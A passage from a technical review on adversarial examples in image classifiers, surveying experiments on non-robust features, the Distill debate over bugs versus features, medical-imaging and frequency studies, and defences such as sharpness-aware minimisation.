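The definitions also admit some features that don't fit the idea behind them. Suppose someone adds to the strong feature a fine pixel pattern that is unrelated to the class but that a small change can greatly alter. The sum correlates with the label, and an attacker can reverse that correlation, so the sum is formally useful and non-robust even though its fragile part contains no information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues concede this point and rely on their experiments to rule out that all non-robust features are of this kind. If they were, a network could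 learn nothing about real pictures from adversarial perturbations.

### Rebuilding pictures from what a robust network uses

Because nobody can directly delete the non-robust features from a photograph, Ilyas and colleagues used a network that had already learned to classify images without most of them. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to an $\ell_2$ norm of 0.5. Its last layer is a linear classifier, so the features it uses are the outputs of the layer before, written $g(x)$.

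For each training picture $x$, they took a second training picture at random and adjusted its pixels by 1,000 steps of gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{x_r}\ \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2.$$

The rebuilt picture $x_r$ received the label of $x$ and nearly matches $x$ in every feature that the robust network uses. Its other features should come from the random starting picture, whose class is unrelated to the label, so they should not help predict the label. This assumes that the descent does not change those features, which the researchers could not guarantee.

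They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the standard way, without attacks, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. As a control, they repeated the procedure with $g$ taken from a standard network.

| Training method and pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
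| Adversarial, ordinary pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, pictures rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, pictures rebuilt from a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The control network has almost no robustness, so rebuilding alone doesn't produce it. Accuracy at the smaller budget fell by at most two points, levelling off at about 48%, with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a different attack loss, so weak attacks don't explain the result either. New networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the rebuilt pictures do not just encode the first network's weights.

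The same training procedure produces a fragile network from ordinary pictures and a much less fragile one from rebuilt pictures, so part of the cause is in the data. But the network trained on rebuilt pictures is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one, with 21.85% accuracy under attack against 70.90% at the larger budget. Ilyas and colleagues explained part of this gap at the smaller budget. The new network's accuracy under attack was 77.3% on the rebuilt pictures it had trained on, 62.5% on unseen rebuilt pictures and 48.3% on ordinary test pictures. Some robustness fails to generalise to unseen pictures, and some is lost because rebuilt pictures differ from real ones. The procedure also begins with an adversarially trained network, so it doesn't remove the need for adversarial training.

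### Pictures that look mislabelled

Removing fragile features makes a network sturdier, but this leaves open how much those features can predict without help. To find out, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only non-robust features point to the right class:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures in the standard way.
2. Choose a target class for every training picture.
3. Use 100 steps of PGD to change the picture, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, until the network assigns it to the target class.
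4. Store the changed picture with the target class as its label and discard the true label.
5. Train a new network on the stored pictures, again in the standard way, and test it on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

A change of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each value by about 2/255. A person looking through the new training set would see ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a clear picture of a cat marked "ship". If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, training on them would not help a new network recognise real ships.

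In one version, they drew the target at random from all the classes. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every dog "frog". They also ran both versions with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs from ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet test pictures |
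|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, guessing gives 10%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. On Restricted ImageNet, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%, because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes. But the relabelled training sets don't favour that answer, because with random targets all nine labels are about equally common, and with fixed targets the dogs carry another class's label.

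The fixed-target version is the stronger test. With random targets, a picture's visible content does not predict its label, but the perturbation may shift visible features slightly towards the target, for example by making a cat look a little more like a ship. A network could learn from these shifts because no visible feature consistently points to a different class. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributes at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to this effect. With fixed targets, a much stronger signal opposes the shifts, because every cat is labelled "deer". A network that learned this rule would classify the cats in the test set as deer and get almost every picture wrong. To reach 43.7% accuracy, it must rely on patterns that point to the true class in ordinary pictures and that often outweigh what it learned about shapes.

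This result is also evidence about what standard training picks up when it has a choice, since the rule about shapes fits every picture in the fixed-target training set. To check how far the network followed that rule, Ilyas and colleagues moved every test label on by one class. The network's answers matched the moved labels only 16.2% of the time. The outcome reversed when they made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, whose predictions such small changes rarely alter. A new network trained on those pictures matched the moved labels 65.5% of the time and the true ones 5.8% of the time. With random targets, the adversarially trained network's perturbations still led to 25.2% accuracy, which suggests that some visible information does leak.

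Two details make the main figures more credible. Ilyas and colleagues reported accuracy at the end of training instead of picking the best point in training, because held-out pictures from a relabelled set would have been a poor guide to accuracy on real ones. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected separately, and measured 55% accuracy with random targets and 44% with fixed ones. So the networks had not merely adapted to a test set that researchers had reused for years.

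The patterns in the perturbations are therefore fragile and carry real information about the classes. Features that combine a useful robust part with a useless fragile part can't explain this, because the new network would have learned nothing from perturbations of the useless part. Accidental patterns in the training sample can't explain it either, unless they also happen to appear in the test pictures.

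### Which architectures learn from another network's perturbations

If different networks learn the same fragile features from the data, a perturbation that reverses those features for one network should often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation of transfer with five architectures. They trained each one on the fixed-target pictures made with a ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary test pictures. They also trained each one on ordinary data and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it.

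The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from its perturbations. The relation also held when an attack counted as a success only if it produced the attacker's chosen class, which is a stricter measure than counting any wrong answer.

Five architectures are a small sample, and one that resembles a ResNet-50 could share its quirks along with its useful features. Still, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) provides some further evidence that transfer and usable information go together. Nakkiran deliberately made adversarial examples that do not transfer, and a new network could not learn to classify ordinary pictures from them.

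### Medical images

Relabelling can show that a collection of pictures contains fragile, predictive patterns without revealing what they look like. It can also show how common these patterns are outside photographs of animals and vehicles. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) applied the random-target version to five sets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The sets contain tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), slices from CT scans (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST).

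They reduced every image to 32 by 32 pixels and allowed changes of up to 4/255 per value. Since some classes are much larger than others, they reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each class. Networks trained only on perturbed, relabelled images scored well above chance on all five ordinary test sets. They reached 59.2% on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on the chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

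Mouton and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, to see how accurate a network can be when it relies mostly on robust features. Standard networks were 2 to 12 percentage points more accurate on clean images from every set. Standard training reached 88.6% on tissue slides and 82.9% on retinal scans, compared with 76.1% and 72.6% for adversarial training. On the pneumonia set, the adversarially trained network reached 83.7%, only two points above the network that had learned from relabelled perturbations.

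Under AutoAttack with the same budget, the standard networks got almost nothing right, while the adversarially trained ones still got between 57% and 74% right. The adversarially trained networks were also more accurate on images damaged by blur, noise, contrast changes and similar effects, on every dataset except the chest X-rays. On damaged retinal scans, for example, they averaged 60.9%, against 27.7% for standard networks. Mouton and colleagues created this damage artificially, so images from another hospital might give different results.

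The signal in the relabelled medical images is faint and formally non-robust, at least for a budget of 4/255, because changes of that size are enough to make it indicate another class. It may also be scattered. In a CT slice of a kidney, the pixels that most affected the standard network's answer formed a noise-like pattern, while those that affected the robust network's answer lay mainly around the kidney, but this is only one example. The claim that specialists can't see the patterns is inferred from the small size of the changes and wasn't tested with specialists. Mouton and colleagues also used only random targets, so leakage of visible features could account for some of the accuracy.

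### Fine detail in photographs

Fine detail is one candidate for the invisible patterns. A Fourier transform separates a picture into the waves that add up to it. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and make up broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves vary rapidly and make up edges, grain and fine texture. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split each CIFAR-10 picture into two, one containing all waves up to a chosen frequency $r$ and the other containing the rest.

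Wang and colleagues show eight test pictures, each split at $r = 12$ into a low-frequency and a high-frequency version. A standard network misclassifies the low-frequency version, which looks almost the same as the original to a person, but correctly classifies the high-frequency version, which is barely visible. Because the researchers selected these pictures, the results prove that a network can depend on nearly invisible detail, but not that it usually does.

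Another of their experiments suggests that it usually doesn't depend on such detail alone. They trained networks on only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency versions and tested them on ordinary pictures:

| Frequency $r$ at the split | Trained on low frequencies | Trained on high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

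Every network classified at least 93% of its own training pictures correctly, so those trained on fine detail had learned something, but little of it helped with ordinary pictures. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to fine detail, because a network trained only on high frequencies has never seen the broad shapes that dominate an ordinary picture, and they may confuse it. Still, *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that networks use high frequencies much less than low and middle ones.

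Fine detail is often faint and spread over the whole picture, but that doesn't make it non-robust in the formal sense. Wang and colleagues show that if people judge a picture by its low-frequency version alone, and a network changes its answer when the fine detail is removed, then the network can't be both accurate and robust on that picture. This holds only if the perturbation budget is larger than the distance between the picture and its low-frequency version. Removing all the fine detail from a picture full of sharp edges could take a much larger change than the usual budgets allow.

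Non-robust features can also be low-frequency. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) describes attacks that change only low frequencies, and cites earlier work in which the best defences of the time were nearly as vulnerable to such attacks as undefended networks. Adversarial training doesn't simply remove a network's reliance on fine detail. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, removing the highest frequencies hardly affected an adversarially trained network, but removing those above $r = 4$ affected it much more than it affected a standard network.

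Sometimes a network needs only a particular set of frequencies to recognise a class. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) presents a method that searches for such sets by testing frequencies jointly. Among ten ImageNet classes, it found strong shortcuts for six, including airliners, frogs and container ships. An earlier method that tested frequencies one at a time had found strong shortcuts only for zebras and Siamese cats. One would expect this difference if several frequencies that are weak cues individually form a reliable cue together. Such a cue can be easy to see, as zebra stripes are, but people may not be used to sorting pictures by frequency. Whether a small change can reverse the cue depends on how strong the waves at those frequencies are.

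### Recorded race in X-rays

Radiology provides striking evidence that networks can use information people don't notice. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, from medical images alone. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random patient from a group a higher score than a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

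On three large collections of chest X-rays, the networks predicted whether patients were Asian, Black or White with AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99. On collections they had not trained on, they still reached 0.91 to 0.98. Networks also predicted race from CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck, with somewhat lower scores.

The obvious explanations account for little of this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove bone-density information left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95. Disease may matter more than these figures suggest, because a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75.

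Gichoya and colleagues could not trace the signal for race to any part of the image. Their preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports tests on X-rays divided into a grid of nine squares. Blanking out any one square still left the AUC for distinguishing White patients from all others at 0.90 or 0.91. A network that saw only one square reached 0.87 or 0.88 with a square from the top row, about 0.81 with one from the middle row, and between 0.60 and 0.75 with one from the bottom row. Networks trained on images filtered to keep only high frequencies also performed well, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise the images as X-rays.

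"Scattered" could describe many separate weak cues, like those in the artificial problem, or a single property of the whole image, such as its contrast. There is evidence that overall brightness values matter. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) discarded the layout of almost 300,000 X-rays and kept only the share of pixels at each level of grey. A model still predicted race from these shares with an AUC of 0.77. Networks do far better with the full image, so the shares explain at most part of their performance.

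The cause may lie partly in how hospitals take the images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites work by William Lotter that identifies technical settings, such as the position the X-ray is taken from, as major contributors. *RadDiff* (2026), which compares X-rays of White and Asian patients, also attributes the predictions largely to non-biological differences. Gichoya and colleagues doubted that such differences were enough to explain the predictions, because their networks worked across hospitals and when all the images came from one site or one type of machine. The researchers disagree about how much each source contributes, and nobody has yet explained the full signal.

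Radiologists may miss some of the signal only because it is unfamiliar. They don't train to infer race from X-rays and get no feedback on it, and Gichoya and colleagues describe the belief that they can't do it as widely held but tacit. With practice on thousands of labelled images, a radiologist might learn some of the cues. It is harder to imagine anyone learning to read the filtered images or to estimate the exact share of pixels at each grey level.

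It is not known whether the signal is non-robust in the formal sense. Gichoya and colleagues added noise to test images, which reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurred them, which reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72, but they did not search for the worst change within an attacker's budget. As in the artificial problem, a signal's surviving random noise is weak evidence that it would survive an attack. Cues from image settings could be more robust if they change the whole X-ray by more than that budget.

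A network that can predict race does not necessarily use it when diagnosing disease. To test whether a diagnostic network contains race information, researchers freeze everything except the last layer and train a new last layer to predict race. Banerjee and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients with this method. Sutariya and Petersen got only 0.64 overall, using one frontal image per patient and other precautions against bias. On a second collection, cropping the images to the lungs reduced the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. They also cite Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much race information in a diagnostic network as in one trained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs. The ImageNet network had never learned to diagnose anything, so finding race information in a network is not enough to show that its diagnoses depend on it.

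## Whether adversarial examples come from the data or from flaws in the model

The relabelling experiments show that adversarial perturbations can carry real information about the classes, but they don't show how many adversarial examples work this way. A network may also have bugs, meaning flaws unrelated to any pattern in the data, that an attacker could exploit. The difference matters for defence. Better training might remove bugs, but a network that relies on fragile patterns because they predict the label is already doing what its training objective rewards.

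In 2019 the online journal *Distill* invited researchers to comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments and the replies to them. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the relabelling experiments. No commenter reported a failed replication, so the dispute is mostly about what the results mean.

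### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, so it may pick up genuine patterns of that class on the way. Turning a dog into a plane might make the picture slightly bluer, for example, because planes usually appear against the sky. To keep such patterns out, Nakkiran attacked one ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, while trying to leave the answers of ten others unchanged. The ten differed from the first only in their random starting weights. If $f$ is the attacked network, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ are the others, $y$ is the true class and $t$ is the target, the attack looks for a small change that minimises

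$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y).$$

On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as PGD at 99.6%. But a newly trained network not used in the attack assigned the target label to 52.1% of PGD's examples and only 0.8% of Nakkiran's.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which every cat is labelled "deer". A new network trained on the PGD pictures labelled 23.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly. One trained on the non-transferring pictures got 2.5% right, well below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned to match visible shapes to the moved labels. Its answers agreed with those labels 75.9% of the time. The non-transferring perturbations reliably fool one network, but another network can learn almost nothing from them.

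Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that such bugs exist, but that fixing them won't end the problem as long as some attacks work by reversing useful features. They also counted Nakkiran's result as further evidence that attacks transfer because networks share useful but fragile features. The reply is fair, although the original paper's title suggests the stronger claim that Nakkiran refuted.

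Nakkiran's replication with ordinary PGD does weaken another part of the reply. Engstrom and colleagues stress that networks trained on fixed-target pictures learn the fragile patterns in preference to the visible shapes. But with Nakkiran's $\ell_\infty$ attack, 40.4% of answers followed the shapes and 23.7% followed the fragile patterns. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5, 27.3% followed the shapes and 33.2% the fragile patterns. So networks can learn fragile patterns even when the shapes indicate a different label, but which they follow more often depends on the attack.

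### Fragility from fitting wrong labels

Nakkiran also built a data distribution with no features that are fragile by any sensible definition. Every picture is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all black (every value $-1$) or all white (every value $+1$), with random noise of up to 0.1 on each value. One label in ten is wrong. A classifier that checks whether the picture is mostly dark or mostly light can tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker changes every value by almost 0.9.

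A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels was far more fragile. A change of 0.01 per value flipped its answer on almost every test picture. Nakkiran argues that to fit the wrong labels, the network must classify some black squares as "white", and only the pixel noise distinguishes those squares from the rest, so small changes in the pixels have to produce large changes in its output. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier.

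A network trained on the squares is fragile because it fits accidents of the sample. This differs from the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where the most accurate classifier is fragile and more data doesn't help. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and pointed out that the same architecture is not vulnerable on squares without wrong labels or overfitting. So the architecture and optimiser don't by themselves make a network fragile on every dataset.

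### What the formal definition lets in

Nakkiran called Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature vacuous and declined to use it. For any robust feature, one can define a second feature that has the same value on every picture the data distribution can produce and the opposite value everywhere else. The two are equally useful. But if a small change can move a picture outside the distribution, it can reverse the second feature, which is then formally non-robust. Nearly every distribution has non-robust features in this sense, so one cannot tell from their existence whether a particular dataset makes networks fragile.

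In linear features, the problem is easier to see. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, considered features of the form $a^\top x$, scaled to have variance one, and showed that their correlation with the label under attack splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \;-\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}.$$

The left-hand term is the feature's ordinary usefulness. In the right-hand term, $\|a\|_*$ is the most an attacker with a budget of 1 can change $a^\top x$, and $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is how much $a^\top x$ varies in the data.

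Goh computed both terms for trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, using the main directions in which the pictures vary as features. High-frequency directions were less useful and less robust, and no single direction stood out as useful but fragile. Goh could make useful but fragile features in two ways. One was to add up many fragile directions that were each nearly useless, as in the average of 10,000 weak features. In that example, averaging multiplies both terms by about 32, so the combined feature becomes very useful but stays just as easy to reverse.

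Goh's other construction mixed a robust, useful direction with a fragile, useless one, a loophole that Ilyas and colleagues concede. Goh found it surprising that the fixed-target experiment distinguishes the two constructions, since the definition does not. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the definition that motivated them. Goh called it an open problem to find a definition that separates the two cases.

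### Leaked shapes and borrowed mistakes

Goh estimated how much visible information leaks into the random-target pictures using a linear model with only ten features, taken from a robust linear classifier. The model scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, about 13 points better than guessing. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result of Ilyas and colleagues. Their CIFAR-10 result was 63.3%, so the leaked share may be larger than the comparison suggests. A nonlinear model might also find more leaked information.

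With fixed targets, the same test gave 6.8% accuracy, which is worse than random guessing. Goh agrees with Engstrom and colleagues that leakage doesn't explain the results for the fixed-target version.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations mattered at all. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, ran it on the 50,000 training pictures and kept the 18,768 it got wrong, unaltered, with its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained only on these mislabelled pictures reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

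Wallace describes this as distillation, meaning that the labels pass on what the first network learned, even when every label is wrong. On this view, the relabelling experiments copy a classifier and reveal little about adversarial perturbations.

Engstrom and colleagues said they had already proposed that the new network copies the first network's features. If those features didn't predict the classes of new pictures, a copy of them wouldn't either. They also pointed to Nakkiran's non-transferring adversarial examples. As in Wallace's experiments, the attacked network's predictions match the pictures' labels, but a new network trained on these pictures learns nothing useful. Labels that match a trained network's predictions are therefore not enough for useful learning, and the content of the perturbation matters. Still, Wallace's results show that learning from apparently wrong labels is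 less specific to adversarial examples than it first seemed.

### Fragile parts of visible patterns

Ilyas and colleagues treat robust and non-robust features as separate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns that people see. For example, the texture of a dog's nose predicts "dog", but a small change can disguise it without changing the dog's overall shape. An attack that alters many such details could look like noise even though the details are real features of dogs.

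They tested this by combining the two constructions of Ilyas and colleagues. They trained networks on relabelled perturbations so that the networks would rely on non-robust features. They then tested them on pictures rebuilt from an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should predict the class. If the two kinds of feature were independent, networks trained with random targets would do no better than guessing, and those trained with fixed targets would do worse because the visible shapes would mislead them.

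On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, networks trained with random targets scored 21% to 23%, and those trained with fixed targets scored 11% to 14%. The fixed-target margin over guessing is small, but it was larger on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the scores were 22% to 24%. Springer and colleagues give 11% for guessing there, which assumes the classes are equally common. The rebuilt pictures may also contain non-robust features that the construction failed to remove. Even then, copying a robust network's features would have also copied fragile, predictive patterns, which is close to what the hypothesis says.

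The transfer of adversarial examples between networks provides further support. Examples made against a slightly robust network (trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of about 1/16) caused other networks to output the attacker's chosen label far more often than examples made against a standard network did. Springer and colleagues infer that slightly robust features are more widely shared between networks than the most fragile ones.

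### Whether the patterns are real

Ang Li and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that a truly useful feature should help under different ways of training, not only when a network learns from labels. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures from a standard network and from a robust one, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and trained networks on them with three methods that use no labels: contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent altered copies of the same picture alike; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion, which trains it to remove noise. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its internal features, using the labels of the rebuilt pictures.

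Li and colleagues scored each result as a fraction of the accuracy that the same method reaches with ordinary pictures. The lowest score was 0.79 on pictures rebuilt from the robust network and 0.31 on those rebuilt from the standard network. Attacks transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even with the same architecture. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

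The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title. A picture rebuilt from a standard network looks like the random picture it started from, and only faint changes connect it to its label. Training without labels does little to reward representing those changes, so it isn't surprising that a linear classifier can't recover them afterwards. The experiment shows that other objectives give these patterns less weight, which is useful to anyone choosing how to train a network. The supervised results show that the patterns do predict labels in new photographs, and this experiment doesn't contradict that.

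A pattern that is useful on average can also point to the wrong answer on particular pictures. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' mistakes to non-robust features. If two classifiers make different errors, there will be some pictures that only one of them gets right, so finding such photographs proves little by itself. But the explanation is consistent with a classifier relying on correlations that don't hold for every picture.

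The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, suggests that a predictive pattern may be an artefact, which the method of observation produces in response to the object, rather than a real property of the object or noise. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light source is, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light source. Similarly, the sum of a limited number of smooth waves overshoots wherever the signal it approximates jumps, and the overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value there.

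Buckner warns against dismissing non-robust features as artefacts just because people can't see them. Many birds, for example, have a fourth type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. He proposes checking whether a pattern turns up under quite different methods, and whether changing it changes the thing it is supposed to indicate.

Non-robust features do well on the first check when researchers vary the architecture, but badly when they vary the training objective. They fail the second check for photographs of animals, because the labels record people's judgement, and people still call a picture a cat after the pattern in it has changed. In protein folding, Buckner's main example, the correct answer is a physical fact rather than a human judgement, so a pattern that nobody understands might pass. The distinction matters little to an attacker, who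 can exploit an artefact as easily as a real property.

### How many attacks are bugs

Nakkiran proved that bugs exist, and the relabelling experiments proved that useful but fragile features exist too. Crawford and colleagues estimated how often a standard attack uses each. They assume that networks which differ only in their random starting weights learn much the same patterns from the data. If so, a perturbation that changes one of these patterns should affect all the networks, while one that exploits a bug should affect only the network under attack.

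For each attacked network they trained four more with the same architecture and data, and averaged the four sets of class probabilities into one output, $\tilde f$. They measured how far a perturbation moves this output by the Jensen–Shannon distance (JS), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. They then divided by the average distance between ordinary pictures of the original class and the target class:

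$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between ordinary pictures of the two classes}}.$$

A score near 1 means the other networks respond as if one class had replaced the other. If the score is near 0, they hardly respond, and the example is probably a bug.

Two checks support this reading. In the first, networks were trained on adversarial examples made with Nakkiran's method, which are designed not to transfer to other networks. These networks reached only 11.3% accuracy on ordinary pictures with random target labels and 7.8% with fixed ones. In the second, adversarial examples went through the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary ones with a budget of 16/255 kept their target label 95% of the time, while 86% of the non-transferring ones went back to their original label.

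The results for a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, under 100 steps of PGD, depend heavily on the budget. The last two columns count only successful attacks:

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Robust accuracy | Score below 0.01 | Score below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

At 1/255, bugs account for between about a quarter and two thirds of successful attacks, depending on the threshold. The attack lowers accuracy from 94.1% to 66.5%, so under the looser threshold, bugs cause errors on roughly 18 of every 100 test pictures. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, almost every successful attack changes patterns that the other networks also use.

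The 0.2% figure covers only the adversarial examples that PGD finds. At the same budget, Nakkiran's attack found a non-transferring example for nearly every picture. Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive patterns shape the loss most strongly during training, so an attack that follows the gradient tends to find them once its budget is large enough. A defence that protected only those patterns could leave many bugs for a different attack to find.

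The 64.3% may also be inaccurate. With a tiny budget, the attack succeeds mainly on pictures that already lie close to the attacked network's boundary. A slight shift in a shared pattern could push such a picture across that boundary while barely changing the average of the other four networks, and the metric would count it as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of example probably lie on a continuum. The metric can also mistake a bug for a pattern in the data, because all five networks have the same architecture and a weakness built into it would affect them all. One candidate is interference between features that a network stores in overlapping directions, which *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) investigates.

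### Removing bugs without removing fragile features

In plots of the loss around individual pictures, Crawford and colleagues saw that bugs sit in narrow pits. A small random change to the picture is often enough to leave the pit, whereas examples that use shared patterns lie in regions about as smooth as those around ordinary pictures. This suggested a connection with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters themselves change slightly:

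$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\nu\|\le r} L(\theta+\nu, x, y)\Big].$$

The SAM formula resembles adversarial training, except that the worst-case change $\nu$ applies to the network instead of the picture. Earlier researchers had noticed that SAM gives some robustness to very small attacks without lowering clean accuracy, and guessed that it leads networks to learn more robust features.

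Crawford and colleagues found a different reason. At 1/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and reduced the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the smallest change that altered the shared patterns had an average Euclidean length of 0.38 with both standard training and SAM, compared with 1.61 with adversarial training. SAM seems to remove many bugs but leave the fragile features as fragile as they were. By 5/255, robust accuracy was 0.7% with both SAM and standard training. As Engstrom and colleagues had predicted in 2019, fixing bugs was not enough.

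### Why cleaning the data falls short

The opposite strategy is to remove the fragile features from the data. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by using a robust network to rebuild pictures. Li and colleagues used AutoAttack, a stronger attack, to test networks trained on such pictures. They measured 18.9% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, compared with the 21.85% originally reported, so the result largely holds up. It doesn't extend to larger attacks, such as the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 that Crawford and colleagues used, which allows changes more than three times as long in $\ell_2$ distance. At that budget, standard training on rebuilt pictures gave 2.0% robust accuracy, while adversarial training on ordinary pictures gave 61.6%.

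Li and colleagues took the weakness of networks trained on rebuilt pictures as a sign that robust features alone can't make a network robust, because part of the vulnerability lies in the model. If so, successful attacks on these networks should mostly be bugs. At 8/255, only 9.6% of them scored below 0.10 and so counted as bugs. The share rises to 40.3% at 3/255, but even there bugs explain only about 17 points of a 41-point gap. Most of the gap comes from fragile features that the rebuilding was supposed to remove.

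Crawford and colleagues confirmed this by using the new network to rebuild the pictures again. The rebuilt pictures looked like the random pictures that the procedure had started from, as happens with a standard network. If the new network had learned robust features, they should have looked like the classes in their labels, as happens with an adversarially trained network.

The entanglement that Springer and colleagues describe offers an explanation. A rebuilt picture of a dog still shows a nose, fur and edges, and their fine details also predict the label. Standard training can use those details just as it does in the original picture. Whether a picture supplies a robust or a non-robust feature depends partly on how the network processes it, so filtering the pictures in advance cannot guarantee that the network will use only robust features. Non-robust features still explain most of the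 attacks that PGD finds at the usual perturbation budget, but a defender who wants a network to ignore them has to change the training objective as well as the data.

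## Why gradient descent can miss a robust solution that exists

In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, every highly accurate classifier is fragile, so no training method could find one that is both highly accurate and robust. But training can also produce a fragile network when an equally accurate and far more robust one exists. In that case, the fragility comes from which network gradient descent finds, and a different training method might gain robustness without losing accuracy.

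### Implicit bias

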